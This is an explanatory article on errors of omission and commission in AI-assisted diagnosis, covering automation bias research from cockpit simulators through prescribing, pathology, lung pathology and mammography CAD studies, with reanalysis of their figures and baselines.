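# Errors of omission and commission in AI-assisted diagnosis

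## What are errors of omission and commission in AI-assisted diagnosis?

Clinicians now read many scans, slides and patient records with software that marks possible disease, scores a patient's risk or drafts an opinion. This software can lead them to make two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, although other evidence showed it. An error of commission is following the software's wrong output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Psychologists who studied automated cockpits in the 1990s gave the terms these meanings and traced both errors to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself.

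Suppose a woman of 58 comes for routine breast screening. Her mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, shows a faint distortion on the left side that is an early cancer. The radiologist must decide whether to recall her for further tests or send her home until her next screening. Reading the mammogram on his own, he would notice the distortion and recall her.

Suppose the radiologist now has an AI that marks suspicious areas, and it marks nothing on the patient's images. He has forty more women's images to read before lunch, and with no marks to look at, he checks her left breast faster than he otherwise would and clears her. This is an error of omission because the distortion was visible on the screen, but he didn't consider it.

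With an AI that labels every case, the radiologist might notice the distortion and plan to recall the patient, then see that the label is "benign". He looks again, decides that he is probably seeing overlapping tissue, and drops the recall. Following the incorrect label is an error of commission. It would also be one if he had seen the label first and accepted it without examining the image himself.

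In both versions the woman goes home with an untreated cancer. An error of commission can also lead to an unnecessary recall. If she were healthy and the AI circled a harmless old scar, a radiologist would make this error by recalling her without checking her earlier images, which show the same scar.

Saying that the AI caused his mistake assumes that he would have recalled her if he had read alone. If he would have missed the distortion anyway, the AI failed to help him but did not cause the mistake. The comparison is with the unaided baseline, meaning how well the same or comparable clinicians do on the same cases without the aid.

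### What the aid shows, and what its silence means

The mark on the mammogram is a prompt that draws attention to something without naming a diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software of this kind as a medical device. Its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes the software as marking, highlighting or otherwise directing attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. Related software, used for triage, alerts clinicians to urgent images and, under the FDA definition, provides nothing else from its analysis.

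A prompting tool leaves an image unmarked when nothing in it crosses the tool's threshold. The lack of a prompt is evidence that the patient is healthy, although officially the reader should draw no conclusion from it and search as carefully as before. In *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual paper on how to evaluate clinical AI, Karraz and Shahin (2026) imagine a chest X-ray tool that detects 95% of lung nodules. Suppose that 1 patient in 100 has a nodule and that the tool leaves 80% of nodule-free images unmarked. Among 10,000 patients, it will leave 7,925 images unmarked, and 5 of those will contain a nodule. An unmarked image therefore lowers the chance of a nodule from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,600. A radiologist who feels reassured by this is reasoning correctly about patients in general, but should not let it replace a careful look at the individual patient's image, which may show a nodule plainly.

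Software that gives a label or score returns a result for every case, such as "benign", "suspicious" or a 12% risk, whereas a prompting tool may show nothing. Even "normal" or a low score is a claim about the patient. US device rules put diagnostic software of this sort in its own class, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. Some scoring tools also sound an alert above a set threshold, so one doctor can read a low result as a score and another can read it as the absence of an alert.

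Language models give written advice, such as a list of possible diagnoses, a recommended test or a draft report. This text can leave out something that belonged in it, such as a possible diagnosis or a nodule visible on the scan. The omission is easy to overlook because the rest of the text can be complete and well written. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

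With all of these aids, the clinician's job shifts from making a judgement to reviewing one. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes this shift with the examples of a flag for lung cancer on an X-ray, a warning of sepsis risk and a drafted message to a patient. It adds that the arrangement assumes people review effectively and consistently, which they often do not.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

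Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the definitions together. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, defines an omission error as overlooking a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error is following the aid's directive or warning "at the expense of verifying it", or despite contradictory information from other sources. The definition of commission errors therefore includes both people who never check the aid and people who check but follow it anyway. Skitka's group ran further studies to find out which is more common.

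The scoring rules in these experiments make the definitions more exact. Students doing a simulated flight task watched gauges while an automated monitor announced events and recommended responses. When the monitor failed to announce an event, Skitka counted an omission only if the student did nothing, because any response, even a wrong one, showed that the student had noticed. When the monitor gave a directive that the gauges contradicted, following it counted as a commission. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges were always accurate and the monitor was not, so it was clear which to believe. Radiologists have no such gauge, and two competent readers may weigh evidence such as a faint distortion differently, so "despite evidence against it" is much harder to score in a clinic than in a cockpit simulator.

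Mosier's wording is slightly wider than Skitka's. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes Mosier's definition of a commission error as occurring when people "inappropriately follow an automated decision aid directive or announcement". The difference between a warning and an announcement matters when the aid can announce that all is well.

Skitka's report already listed medical diagnostics among the fields becoming automated, and the terms moved into medicine over the following decade. Researchers at City University London applied them to prompting software in breast screening, and Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the evidence across fields with a focus on healthcare. Later, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* counted an omission error when participants missed a prescribing error and the software gave no alert,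 and a commission error when they acted on a false alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, and lists medical diagnostics among the areas where researchers have found it.

Some researchers define commission errors more narrowly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, follows a proposal to measure automation bias through negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the aid's wrong output. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, apply the same idea to software agents that read medical images. They count a commission error only when the agent first answered correctly without a tool and then gave up that answer. An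 advantage of the narrow definition is that it excludes cases where the AI changed nothing. The wide definition would count a radiologist who accepts a "benign" label without checking, even if he would have judged the distortion benign on his own. But the narrow definition also excludes a radiologist who reads the label first and never forms his own view, and he may be the more typical user of the software in a busy department.

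### Three pairs that sound the same

Errors of omission and commission are most often confused with false negatives and false positives. A false negative misses a disease that is present, and a false positive reports a disease that is absent. These terms apply to both the software's output and the clinician's final decision, and they describe whether the result is correct, not how the clinician reached it. An error of omission in diagnosis produces a false negative because the clinician has missed something. An error of commission can produce either. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because the software wrongly circled a scar produces a false positive, while one who drops a planned recall because the software labeled a cancer "benign" produces a false negative.

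With diagnostic labels, an error of commission need not be a false alarm that someone acted on. People who know the term from cockpit research sometimes expect it to be one, because the aid in those experiments told people to do things. Some of a clinician's false negatives are errors of neither omission nor commission. If the AI correctly marks the distortion and the radiologist dismisses the mark, he misses a cancer by rejecting good advice. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis on family doctors and prescribing software, calls this an error of dismissal.

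In an older medical usage, an omission is a failure to give care that the patient needed, and a commission is care wrongly given. Goddard's thesis also describes a general version from the study of human error, in which people omit a task or step, or carry it out wrongly by choosing the wrong item, acting too early or too late, or doing too much or too little. Neither version requires a computer. The medical and automation senses are easily confused. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, predicts that automation bias will produce errors of both kinds, and its example of commission is starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection. That is a commission in the medical sense whoever had the idea, but in the automation sense only if the clinician took the timing from the model. In the medical sense, the dropped recall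 is an omission because the woman never gets the tests she needed.

Omission bias, by contrast, is a moral preference that exists without any machine. Karraz and Shahin define it as the tendency to judge harm from inaction as less blameworthy than equal harm from action. A parent shows it by refusing a vaccine because a death from the vaccine would feel worse than a likelier death from the disease. It may still influence the radiologist's decision. He might feel more responsible for a needless biopsy than for a cancer that surfaces two years later, so a "benign" label could make it easier to skip a biopsy he was already inclined to avoid. Skitka's group tested whether the opposite preference, for action over inaction, helped explain the commission errors they observed.

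| Terms | What they sort | The dropped recall |
|---|---|---|
| Omission and commission, automation sense | How the clinician used the aid's output | Commission: he followed a wrong label against what he had seen |
| False negative and false positive | Whether the final call matches the disease | False negative: she has cancer and he clears her |
| Omission and commission, medical sense | Whether the harm came from missing care or from wrong care | Omission: she never gets the further tests |
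| Omission bias | How people judge harm by inaction against harm by action | A possible motive, and no type of error |

### When the output is "normal"

The first row of that table is debatable because the dropped recall fits both error definitions in Goddard's glossary. The glossary defines an omission error as a failure to act because the automation gave no prompt, "or following false negative advice", which includes a wrong "benign". It defines a commission error as the result of erroneously following incorrect advice, which also describes the dropped recall.

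Meyer's study of warning systems, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), found that users made poor use of the information in warnings, and suggested that their trust might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Meyer developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting because a warning has appeared, and reliance is taking no action because none has. Neither term implies a mistake, since both are appropriate responses to a good warning system. They can also vary separately. One radiologist may investigate every mark on the screen and still search unmarked images thoroughly, while another dismisses most marks but accepts unmarked images as normal.

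*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) linked Meyer's terms to Skitka's, with undue compliance leading to errors of commission and undue reliance leading to errors of omission. The match is exact for a warning light, which can indicate that things are fine only by staying unlit, and it also holds for prompts. It fails for a label, which can explicitly indicate that all is well. The radiologist who drops the recall takes no action because the system has indicated that all is well, which is reliance in Meyer's sense and should therefore lead to an omission. But he is also following an explicit output despite contrary evidence, which is commission in Skitka's sense. Meyer's terms sort responses by whether the output points towards alarm or calm, while Skitka's sort them by whether the aid produced an output to follow.

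Karraz and Shahin resolve the question by grouping all reassuring outputs together. They use "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert, a clean read or a low risk score as positive evidence of safety, regardless of the system's miss rate. They argue that the clinician is passive in all of these cases because there is no recommendation to evaluate or resist. This describes a blank screen well, but it is less convincing for a radiologist who has seen a distortion and then reads "benign", since he does have something to resist. They also argue that such errors leave no trace of the AI in the record, but an investigator can find a stored label. So far, they support their case with thought experiments and no data.

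A more workable rule is to classify errors by what the display contained and what the clinician did with it. The error is one of commission if the display contained a claim about the patient, whether "cancer" or "normal", and the clinician adopted it unchecked or against the evidence. It is one of omission if the display contained nothing about the finding and the clinician missed the finding for that reason. For example, suppose a sepsis alarm sounds at a score of 60 out of 100, and a patient who has sepsis scores 8. A doctor who hears no alarm and never examines the feverish patient makes an error of omission. A doctor who suspects sepsis, opens the chart, reads the 8 and cancels the blood cultures makes an error of commission. The hospital's records may not show which of the two happened.

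In the breast screening programme that Alberdi and colleagues studied, the procedure forbade readers to drop a recall after seeing where the software had and had not put its marks. They call a breach of this rule "explicit diagnostic misuse" and list it among the causes of omission errors. That seems right when the reader drops the recall because the software left the area unmarked. But the reader has also given up a correct judgement after consulting the aid, so researchers who count negative consultations would include this case and might report it as a commission error.

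How researchers classify a wrong "normal" matters more if clinicians defer most to reassuring advice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* repeats an earlier source's claim that automation bias is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. The paper gives this only half a sentence, which is thin support. But if the claim is right, the wrong advice that clinicians are most likely to accept is also the kind that researchers classify least consistently, and two studies of the same readings could disagree about whether omissions or commissions are more common.

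## How do researchers show that the machine caused the error?

Suppose a hospital reviews 100 cancers that its software labelled "benign" and finds that its radiologists cleared 60 of them. Some of the 60 may not be errors of commission, because people often miss the same faint cancers that software misses. If the radiologists would have cleared 45 of the 100 cancers without any software, then the software caused about 15 of the 60 mistakes, but nobody can tell from the records which ones.

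A radiologist can make the same error as the software by coincidence, and this is more likely when there are few possible answers. If the only choices are "benign" and "malignant," the two will agree whenever both are wrong, even if the radiologist never looked at the software's label. A wrong answer that matches the AI's is therefore weak evidence that the AI influenced anyone. Researchers should attribute to the AI only the errors beyond the number radiologists make without it.

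The correction for errors that would happen without the machine can be large. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports a study in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. Someone who watched only the first group would have blamed the equipment for every shutdown, although about a third would probably have happened with paper checklists too.

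### Flying with and without the monitor

In Skitka's first experiment for NASA, two groups faced the same events, one with an automated monitor and one without. Each of the 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Most of their attention went to using a joystick to keep a symbol of their aircraft lined up with a moving target. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge strayed into its red zone. A gauge went back to normal after 10 seconds, whether or not the student had noticed.

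Half the students had the monitor. It handled 88 of 100 events correctly and failed to flag six. For the other six, it gave a wrong directive that the map or gauges contradicted.

Students aided by the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and unaided students missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events on the same display, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. Watching the gauges was easy for students who knew that nothing else would do it for them. The monitor therefore accounts for 2.26 omissions per student, more than nine in ten of those the aided group made.

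The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but they missed 2.44 on average, which makes it 59%. The 65% is probably a mistake, since it is also the share of wrong directives they followed (3.92 of six). Aviation Today's coverage of the group's 1999 version gives error rates of 41% for omissions and 65% for commissions, which match these counts.

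Those 3.92 commissions have no stated baseline. Skitka made no comparison because she held that commission errors are "only logically possible" where there is an aid, but a rough baseline can be worked out from the totals in her report. Unaided students averaged 83.68 correct responses over the 100 events. They got 71.85 of the 88 ordinary events right, and 5.82 of the six that the monitor failed to announce to the aided group. The remaining 6.01 must come from the six events where the aided students received wrong directives, so the unaided students scored full marks on those, allowing for rounding. Either no unaided student pressed a wrong button at those moments, in which case the monitor caused every commission, or the scoring gave them the points automatically, in which case nobody measured the baseline. Even then, it is hard to see why many students would have responded to gauges that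 were reading normally.

Students with the monitor still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses, five more than the unaided group. They got about 11 more right on the ordinary events, but 2.3 fewer on the events the monitor missed and 3.9 fewer on those it got wrong. The monitor therefore prevented about eleven errors per student and caused about six. In this experiment, the aid made students worse only on the events where it failed.

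The students did not simply follow the monitor, although their average score was very close to the 88 they would have scored by doing so. On average, they caught 5.6 of its 12 failures and got five of the 88 events it judged correctly wrong. A team can be as accurate as its machine without anyone copying the machine, which is another reason to compare answers event by event.

In Skitka's next experiment, on crews and training, every group had the monitor. The results could therefore show how the safeguards compared, but not how many errors the monitor caused.

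### Both errors in one experiment

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* is the medical study closest to this design. Unlike the flight experiment, it has an unaided rate for commissions as well as omissions. The participants were 120 students in the last two years of medical school. For each of nine invented patients, they read a short history and prescribed from a list of three or eight medicines. In every scenario, one medicine was dangerous for the patient and the others were safe. An independent pharmacist judged the danger to be at least significant in every scenario and potentially lethal in one.

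In three of the nine scenarios the students had no alerts. In another three the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug, and in the last three it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. The researchers randomised which patient went with which condition. They told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the system's built-in drug reference and believe the reference if the two disagreed. The reference was one click away in every scenario, with or without alerts.

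| | No aid | Correct aid | Wrong aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

In the last column, the omission rate is 13.5 percentage points higher than the commission rate. Subtracting the first column shows that the wrong aid added more commissions (56.9 points) than omissions (28.7 points). The students were not good at spotting dangerous drugs even without an aid, so nearly two-thirds of the omissions they made with a wrong aid would have happened anyway, compared with about one in nine of the commissions.

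False alerts may be only about as persuasive as failures to warn, even though they lowered accuracy by about twice as many percentage points. A wrong aid can spoil only the judgements that people would otherwise have got right, and without an aid, students got 50.9% of the dangerous drugs and 92.6% of the safe ones right. Assuming the wrong aid never accidentally helped anyone, it spoiled 56% of the correct judgements about dangerous drugs and 61% of those about safe drugs. A hospital estimating how much extra harm to expect needs the difference in percentage points, while someone studying how strongly people defer needs the share of correct judgements they gave up.

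The 7.4% is a rate of commission errors made without an aid, which Skitka thought impossible because she defined a commission error as following a wrong directive. The prescribing researchers instead counted failures to prescribe a safe drug, which can happen for many reasons. In the scenarios without an aid, the students also left out 75 other medicines that played no part in the test. They left out the safe drug more often when the list was long (12.5%) than when it was short (3.3%), which looks more like copying slips than clinical reasoning. Showing that false alerts caused errors therefore requires a comparison with the unaided scenarios, since no single prescription can establish why a drug was left out.

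Students prescribed 8.3% of the dangerous drugs despite a correct alert. The study counts these cases as omissions, but they are what Goddard calls errors of dismissal, because the students overrode the alert. Some students explained that the patient usually took that dose, or named the condition the drug was meant to treat.

A weakness in the design affects the omission figure. Whenever the software missed the dangerous drug, it also raised a false alert about another drug on the same list. A student who dealt with the alert may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. Part of the rise in omissions could therefore come from the false alert rather than from the software's silence about the real danger. Skitka's experiment avoided this problem because the silences and the wrong directives were separate events.

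The experiment also can't show whether the aid would help or harm in use, because that depends on how often it is wrong. Here it was wrong in half of the aided scenarios. If both kinds of error count equally and students behave the same way however often the aid is wrong, it would have to be right in about two-thirds of scenarios for them to make fewer errors with it than without it. Real prescribing software might be right far more often than that, but its users might also check it less.

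The students' inexperience also matters. They missed half the dangerous drugs unaided, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Experienced prescribers would presumably catch more on their own, so a wrong aid would have more correct judgements to overturn, but they may also be harder to sway. The researchers say that their rates should not be applied to working clinics. The comparison between columns is more robust than any single rate, because the wrong aid raised both kinds of error on short and long lists, whether or not a separate task interrupted the student.

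### Judging the same case twice

These two experiments measure how many extra errors people made, but not which ones they were. To show that the AI caused a particular error, researchers need the same person's answer to the same case with and without the AI.

Researchers count a negative consultation when a clinician gives up a correct judgement after seeing wrong output from the AI. They usually calculate the rate by dividing the number of these cases by the number of all judgements made with the AI. When correct output leads a clinician to fix a mistake, they call it a positive consultation.

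This works for yes-or-no questions. When the answer is a number, a second measure, the weight of advice, captures how far the AI moved someone:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist is estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%, because with fewer tumour cells the test may miss a mutation. The true figure is 15%. She first estimates 18%, which is also below the threshold, then sees the AI's estimate of 48% and settles on 36%. She has moved 18 of the 30 points between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.6. Her new estimate is above the threshold and would lead to the wrong choice of test, so this is a negative consultation. If she had moved only to 24%, the weight would have been 0.2 and her answer would still have led to the right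 choice.

Giving the AI's estimate a high weight is not a mistake in itself. If the AI counts cells better than she does, she should move most of the way towards its estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research finding that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and that 50% would generally be rational when the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate. Family doctors judging cancer risk with an algorithm moved about 54%.

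*Stuck on Suggestions* applies both measures to this task. The participants were 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images without help, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate and the cells it had detected shown on the screen. In each round they had 10 seconds per image for half of the images and no time limit for the rest. The AI was a real model that made its own mistakes. The researchers had trained it on breast tissue from one collection, and it was highly accurate on only about half of the study images.

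The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. With no time limit, their estimates were 13.6 points from the truth without the AI and 11.7 points with it. Under a time limit, they were 15.3 points away without it and 12.2 with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% line, which affects which test a sample qualifies for. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert crossed the line to agree with it. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in the other 38, a negative consultation rate of 7%. The AI probably caused more of these errors than it corrected because most first estimates were already on the correct side.

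A threshold can exaggerate small changes and miss large ones. A change from 26% to 24% crosses it, while a change from 70% to 40% does not. But the 38 spoiled estimates were on average 23.6 points from the truth, so many of them were badly wrong and not just past the threshold.

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The researchers conclude that it made them worse, because the resulting estimates were on average 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without. The evidence for this is weak. Each average comes from 19 estimates that vary widely, with standard deviations of about 20 points, so a gap of eight points could easily arise by chance. The evidence that the experts relied on the AI more when hurried is better. Their average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a modest but statistically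 significant change.

These weights come from a modified formula that always gives a result between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the advice)

For the pathologist who went from 18% to 36%, the normalised formula gives 18 ÷ (18 + 12), which is also 0.6. The two formulas give different results when someone moves away from the advice. If she distrusts the AI and drops to 12%, the original formula gives −0.2, and the negative sign correctly shows that she moved away. The normalised formula gives 0.14, as if she had followed the AI a little. It counts any change as some degree of reliance, including random differences between two estimates that the same person makes two weeks apart.

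The main difficulty with this study is separating the AI's effect from random variation. Pathologists vary a great deal on this task, and no group in the experiment judged the images twice without AI. Some experts would have crossed the 25% line on a second look anyway, and the study counted a negative consultation whenever the AI was on the wrong side too. The unaided round also always came first, so any effect of practice is mixed up with the effect of the AI. A control group that gave two unaided estimates would have shown how many of the 38 negative consultations to attribute to chance or practice. The researchers note that 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% that Goddard's review found in other specialties, but this agreement doesn't show that the AI caused the errors if none of the rates was corrected for people changing their minds on their own.

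The best evidence that the AI influenced the estimates is in the paper's appendix, which separates good advice from bad. When the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, the final estimate gave the AI a weight of 0.74. Part of that weight may not reflect the AI's influence, because a second attempt after a poor first one will usually land nearer the truth, and so nearer to an accurate AI, even if the expert ignores the AI. When the AI was further from the truth than the expert, the weight was 0.30, so the experts discounted bad advice heavily but did not disregard it. Here the same tendency to improve would lower the weight, since only the AI would systematically draw people towards a worse figure.

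More experienced participants relied on the AI less. So did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, though this effect was small and only borderline significant. However, participants who reported more confidence while using the AI had followed it more closely. It would therefore be risky to treat a clinician's confidence in an aided diagnosis as a sign that she had reached it independently.

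### How many would have been wrong anyway?

A trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI for lung pathology, produced the largest recent set of paired readings. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital diagnosed 658 cases, then diagnosed them again after a four-week break. Half the pathologists saw the AI's diagnosis only in the first round, and half only in the second. They had to determine whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there, whether tissue taken during an operation was malignant, which of two types of lung cancer a sample showed, and where a tumour that had spread came from.

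The pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it, and all eight improved. The AI's diagnosis was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings done with it, but in 93 of those 120 (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis was the same wrong one. Guo and colleagues describe this as a high rate of adoption and say that future interfaces should help pathologists judge when to trust the AI.

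The comparison doesn't show that pathologists adopted the AI's error in most of the 93 matching diagnoses, because in 81 of them the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it.

| | Right with the AI | Wrong with the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Wrong without the AI | 4 | 82 | 86 |
| Total | 26 | 94 | 120 |

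(The one extra case among the 82 is a pathologist who was wrong both times but did not end up with the AI's answer.)

On the cases the AI got wrong, unaided pathologists were right only 28% of the time, compared with 83% over all cases, so the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the pathologists. Both also worked from the same evidence, slides with the standard stain, while the correct answers could rest on further stains and later findings. In some of these cases the slide may have shown little to contradict the AI, and it is doubtful whether agreeing with it then counts as an error of commission. When the pathologists saw the AI's wrong answers, their accuracy fell from 28% to 22%, a loss of eight correct readings, which is far less than the 77.5% suggests.

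The choice of denominator can also make the harm look too small. Guo and colleagues report 12 harmful adoptions in 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. That rate is low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong, and it doesn't show much about how pathologists behave when the AI is wrong. The same 12 mistakes are 10% of the readings with a wrong AI output, and 35% of the 34 readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist's own diagnosis was correct. The 35% comes closest to measuring whether a wrong suggestion makes clinicians worse than they would be alone, so it is the figure to compare with the 61% for false alerts among the medical students. The 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions* is a share of all aided readings, so it should be compared with the 0.2%. Those two rates differ mostly because the AI in *Stuck on Suggestions* was wrong much more often.

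Some of the 12 may still be ordinary wavering. The trial contains a partial check on this. Pathologists also went from right to wrong in 20 of the 4,347 readings (about 0.5%) where both the AI and the unaided pathologist were correct, and a correct label can't explain those errors. The check probably understates how often doctors change their minds, since those cases were mostly easier and the correct label would have encouraged them to keep their answer, but 0.5% is still far below 35%.

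The 35% is less certain than 120 readings would suggest, because they come from just 15 cases that the AI got wrong, each read by all eight pathologists. A different 15 cases could easily have given a different share. Seven of the 15 belong to the task of finding where a tumour came from, which had five possible answers. In that task, it is also unclear whether pathologists who were wrong both times gave the same wrong answer. If some of them switched from one wrong organ to the AI's wrong organ, the AI influenced them without making them less accurate.

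The order of the rounds could also hide some of the harm. Half of the pathologists did their "unaided" reading second, four weeks after they had seen the AI's answer. Anyone who remembered a wrong label and repeated it would appear in the table as having been wrong without the AI. Guo and colleagues checked for carry-over by looking at the first round alone, where the AI's benefit was about the same as in the whole trial. This is reassuring about the benefit, which was measured over thousands of readings, but it doesn't rule out carry-over in the few readings where the AI was wrong. Counting only the pathologists who read without the AI first would avoid the problem, but would leave 60 readings of 15 cases.

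## What do clinicians miss when the AI stays silent?

The longest record of what readers do when software fails to mark a cancer comes from breast screening. Since the late 1990s, clinics have been able to buy computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms. If readers studied the images first and drew no conclusion from a lack of marks, CAD could only add to the cancers they had already found. The manufacturer of ImageChecker, an early system, assured users on its label that it did not increase the potential for missed lesions.

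A British trial published in 2004 tested the ImageChecker software with 50 screening professionals. Each of them read mammograms from 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, once with the software and once without. They missed 24.7% of the cancers without it and 24.2% with it. The software had correctly marked 45 of the 60 cancers. If the readers had accepted every correct mark and kept all their own finds, they would have missed only 14.3%.

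Researchers at City University London obtained the trial's data and found that readers had not ignored the software's marks. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) examined cancers that a reader had recalled in one reading and missed in the other. When the software had marked the cancer correctly, readers recalled it only with the software 147 times and only without it 113 times. When it had not, the counts were 73 and 89. So large a difference between the two patterns would seldom arise by chance. Readers also responded to the absence of marks. Among healthy women whose mammograms the software left unmarked, they recalled 15.5% when reading alone and 9.7% when they could see that the software had marked nothing.

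Recall is a crude measure, because a reader can recall a woman who has cancer on the basis of some other feature. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) examined the trial's paper reports, on which readers had marked the features they noticed. Among the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed, about 13.5% of recalls were based on something other than the cancer. With the software, readers noted cancerous features 1.6 percentage points more often when the software had marked them correctly, and 4.7 points less often when it had not. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so neither was visible in the trial's averages.

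### Cancers on blank mammograms

The trial had too few cancers that the software had not marked to measure their effect well, so the City group put together a harder set of cases. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used mammograms from 30 women with cancer and 30 without. Twenty readers from the trial examined them with the software's marks and caught 52% of the cancers. This was lower than the researchers had expected, so they asked 19 other readers to read the same set without the software, and those readers caught 68%.

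| Cancers, by what the software did | Caught without the software | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only in the wrong places (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Left blank (9) | 46% | 21% |

Six experienced readers reviewed the images knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their comments to exclude six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Among the remaining cancers on mammograms the software left unmarked, readers still caught more without the software (54%) than with it (33%), but this comparison included only five cancers.

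The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they thought of the unaided group only after seeing the first results. The group with the software had more radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19), so it was probably not the weaker one. But its members may have been more reluctant to recall patients. They caught fewer of the correctly marked cancers and raised fewer false alarms, although neither difference was statistically significant. General reluctance could explain part of the 25-point gap on blank mammograms, but the gap on correctly marked cancers was only 9 points.

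The readers had learned to expect more of the software. In the trial it had failed to mark about three cancers in ten correctly, but in the new set it failed on 20 of 30, a change the researchers deliberately hid. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. Readers who did not notice the higher miss rate could hardly have adjusted to it.

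The medical publication Patient Care reported a separate test of CAD that showed the same pattern with a smaller loss. Of the cancers the software did not mark, doctors found 37.4% when reading alone and 30.1% when using the software. On the cancers it did mark, the software made almost no difference (82.7% without it and 83.1% with it).

### Which readers gained and which lost

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, returned to the trial to find out whether the software had helped some readers and hindered others. They scored each reader's skill without the software:

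skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy women recalled

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers also rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software.

With the software, the 44 readers who scored below 0.65 caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, making about 32 more correct recalls in total. The six who scored higher caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers, which at least half of all readers had missed unaided, and so made about 13 fewer correct recalls. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones, so the best readers did worse mainly where it gave little help.

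Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they set the boundaries between the groups after seeing where the effects were. Luck may also have inflated the 14.5-point loss, because the six best readers were chosen for their high unaided scores, and people chosen that way tend to score lower the next time. Without the software, these six caught 40% of the harder cancers, while everyone else caught 29%. If that lead was entirely luck, losing it would account for 11 of the 14.5 points. The researchers doubt that this effect mattered much, because skill was only weakly related to the share of cancers a reader caught.

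The 2008 analysis avoided the problem by rating readers on both of their readings. The best 10% to 20% still did worse with the software on moderately difficult cancerous features. However, the software had marked these features correctly, so missing marks cannot explain why these readers did worse. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks may distract strong readers. After seeing many false marks, such readers may also become less concerned about a faint feature when the software marks it.

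### Three routes to a miss

In 2009 Alberdi and colleagues proposed three ways CAD could lead a reader to miss a cancer he would have caught alone. They call these conjectures and do not think the list is complete.

One reason clinicians miss cancers the software doesn't mark is that they spend less time on unmarked images. Most mammograms in the trial carried marks, so unmarked ones stood out, and readers learned from experience that these usually belonged to healthy women. False marks can also weaken the search, even when readers don't rely on the software, because working out why each mark is there takes time and attention from the rest of the image. Making software more sensitive usually adds false marks, so it can leave readers with less attention for what the software fails to mark.

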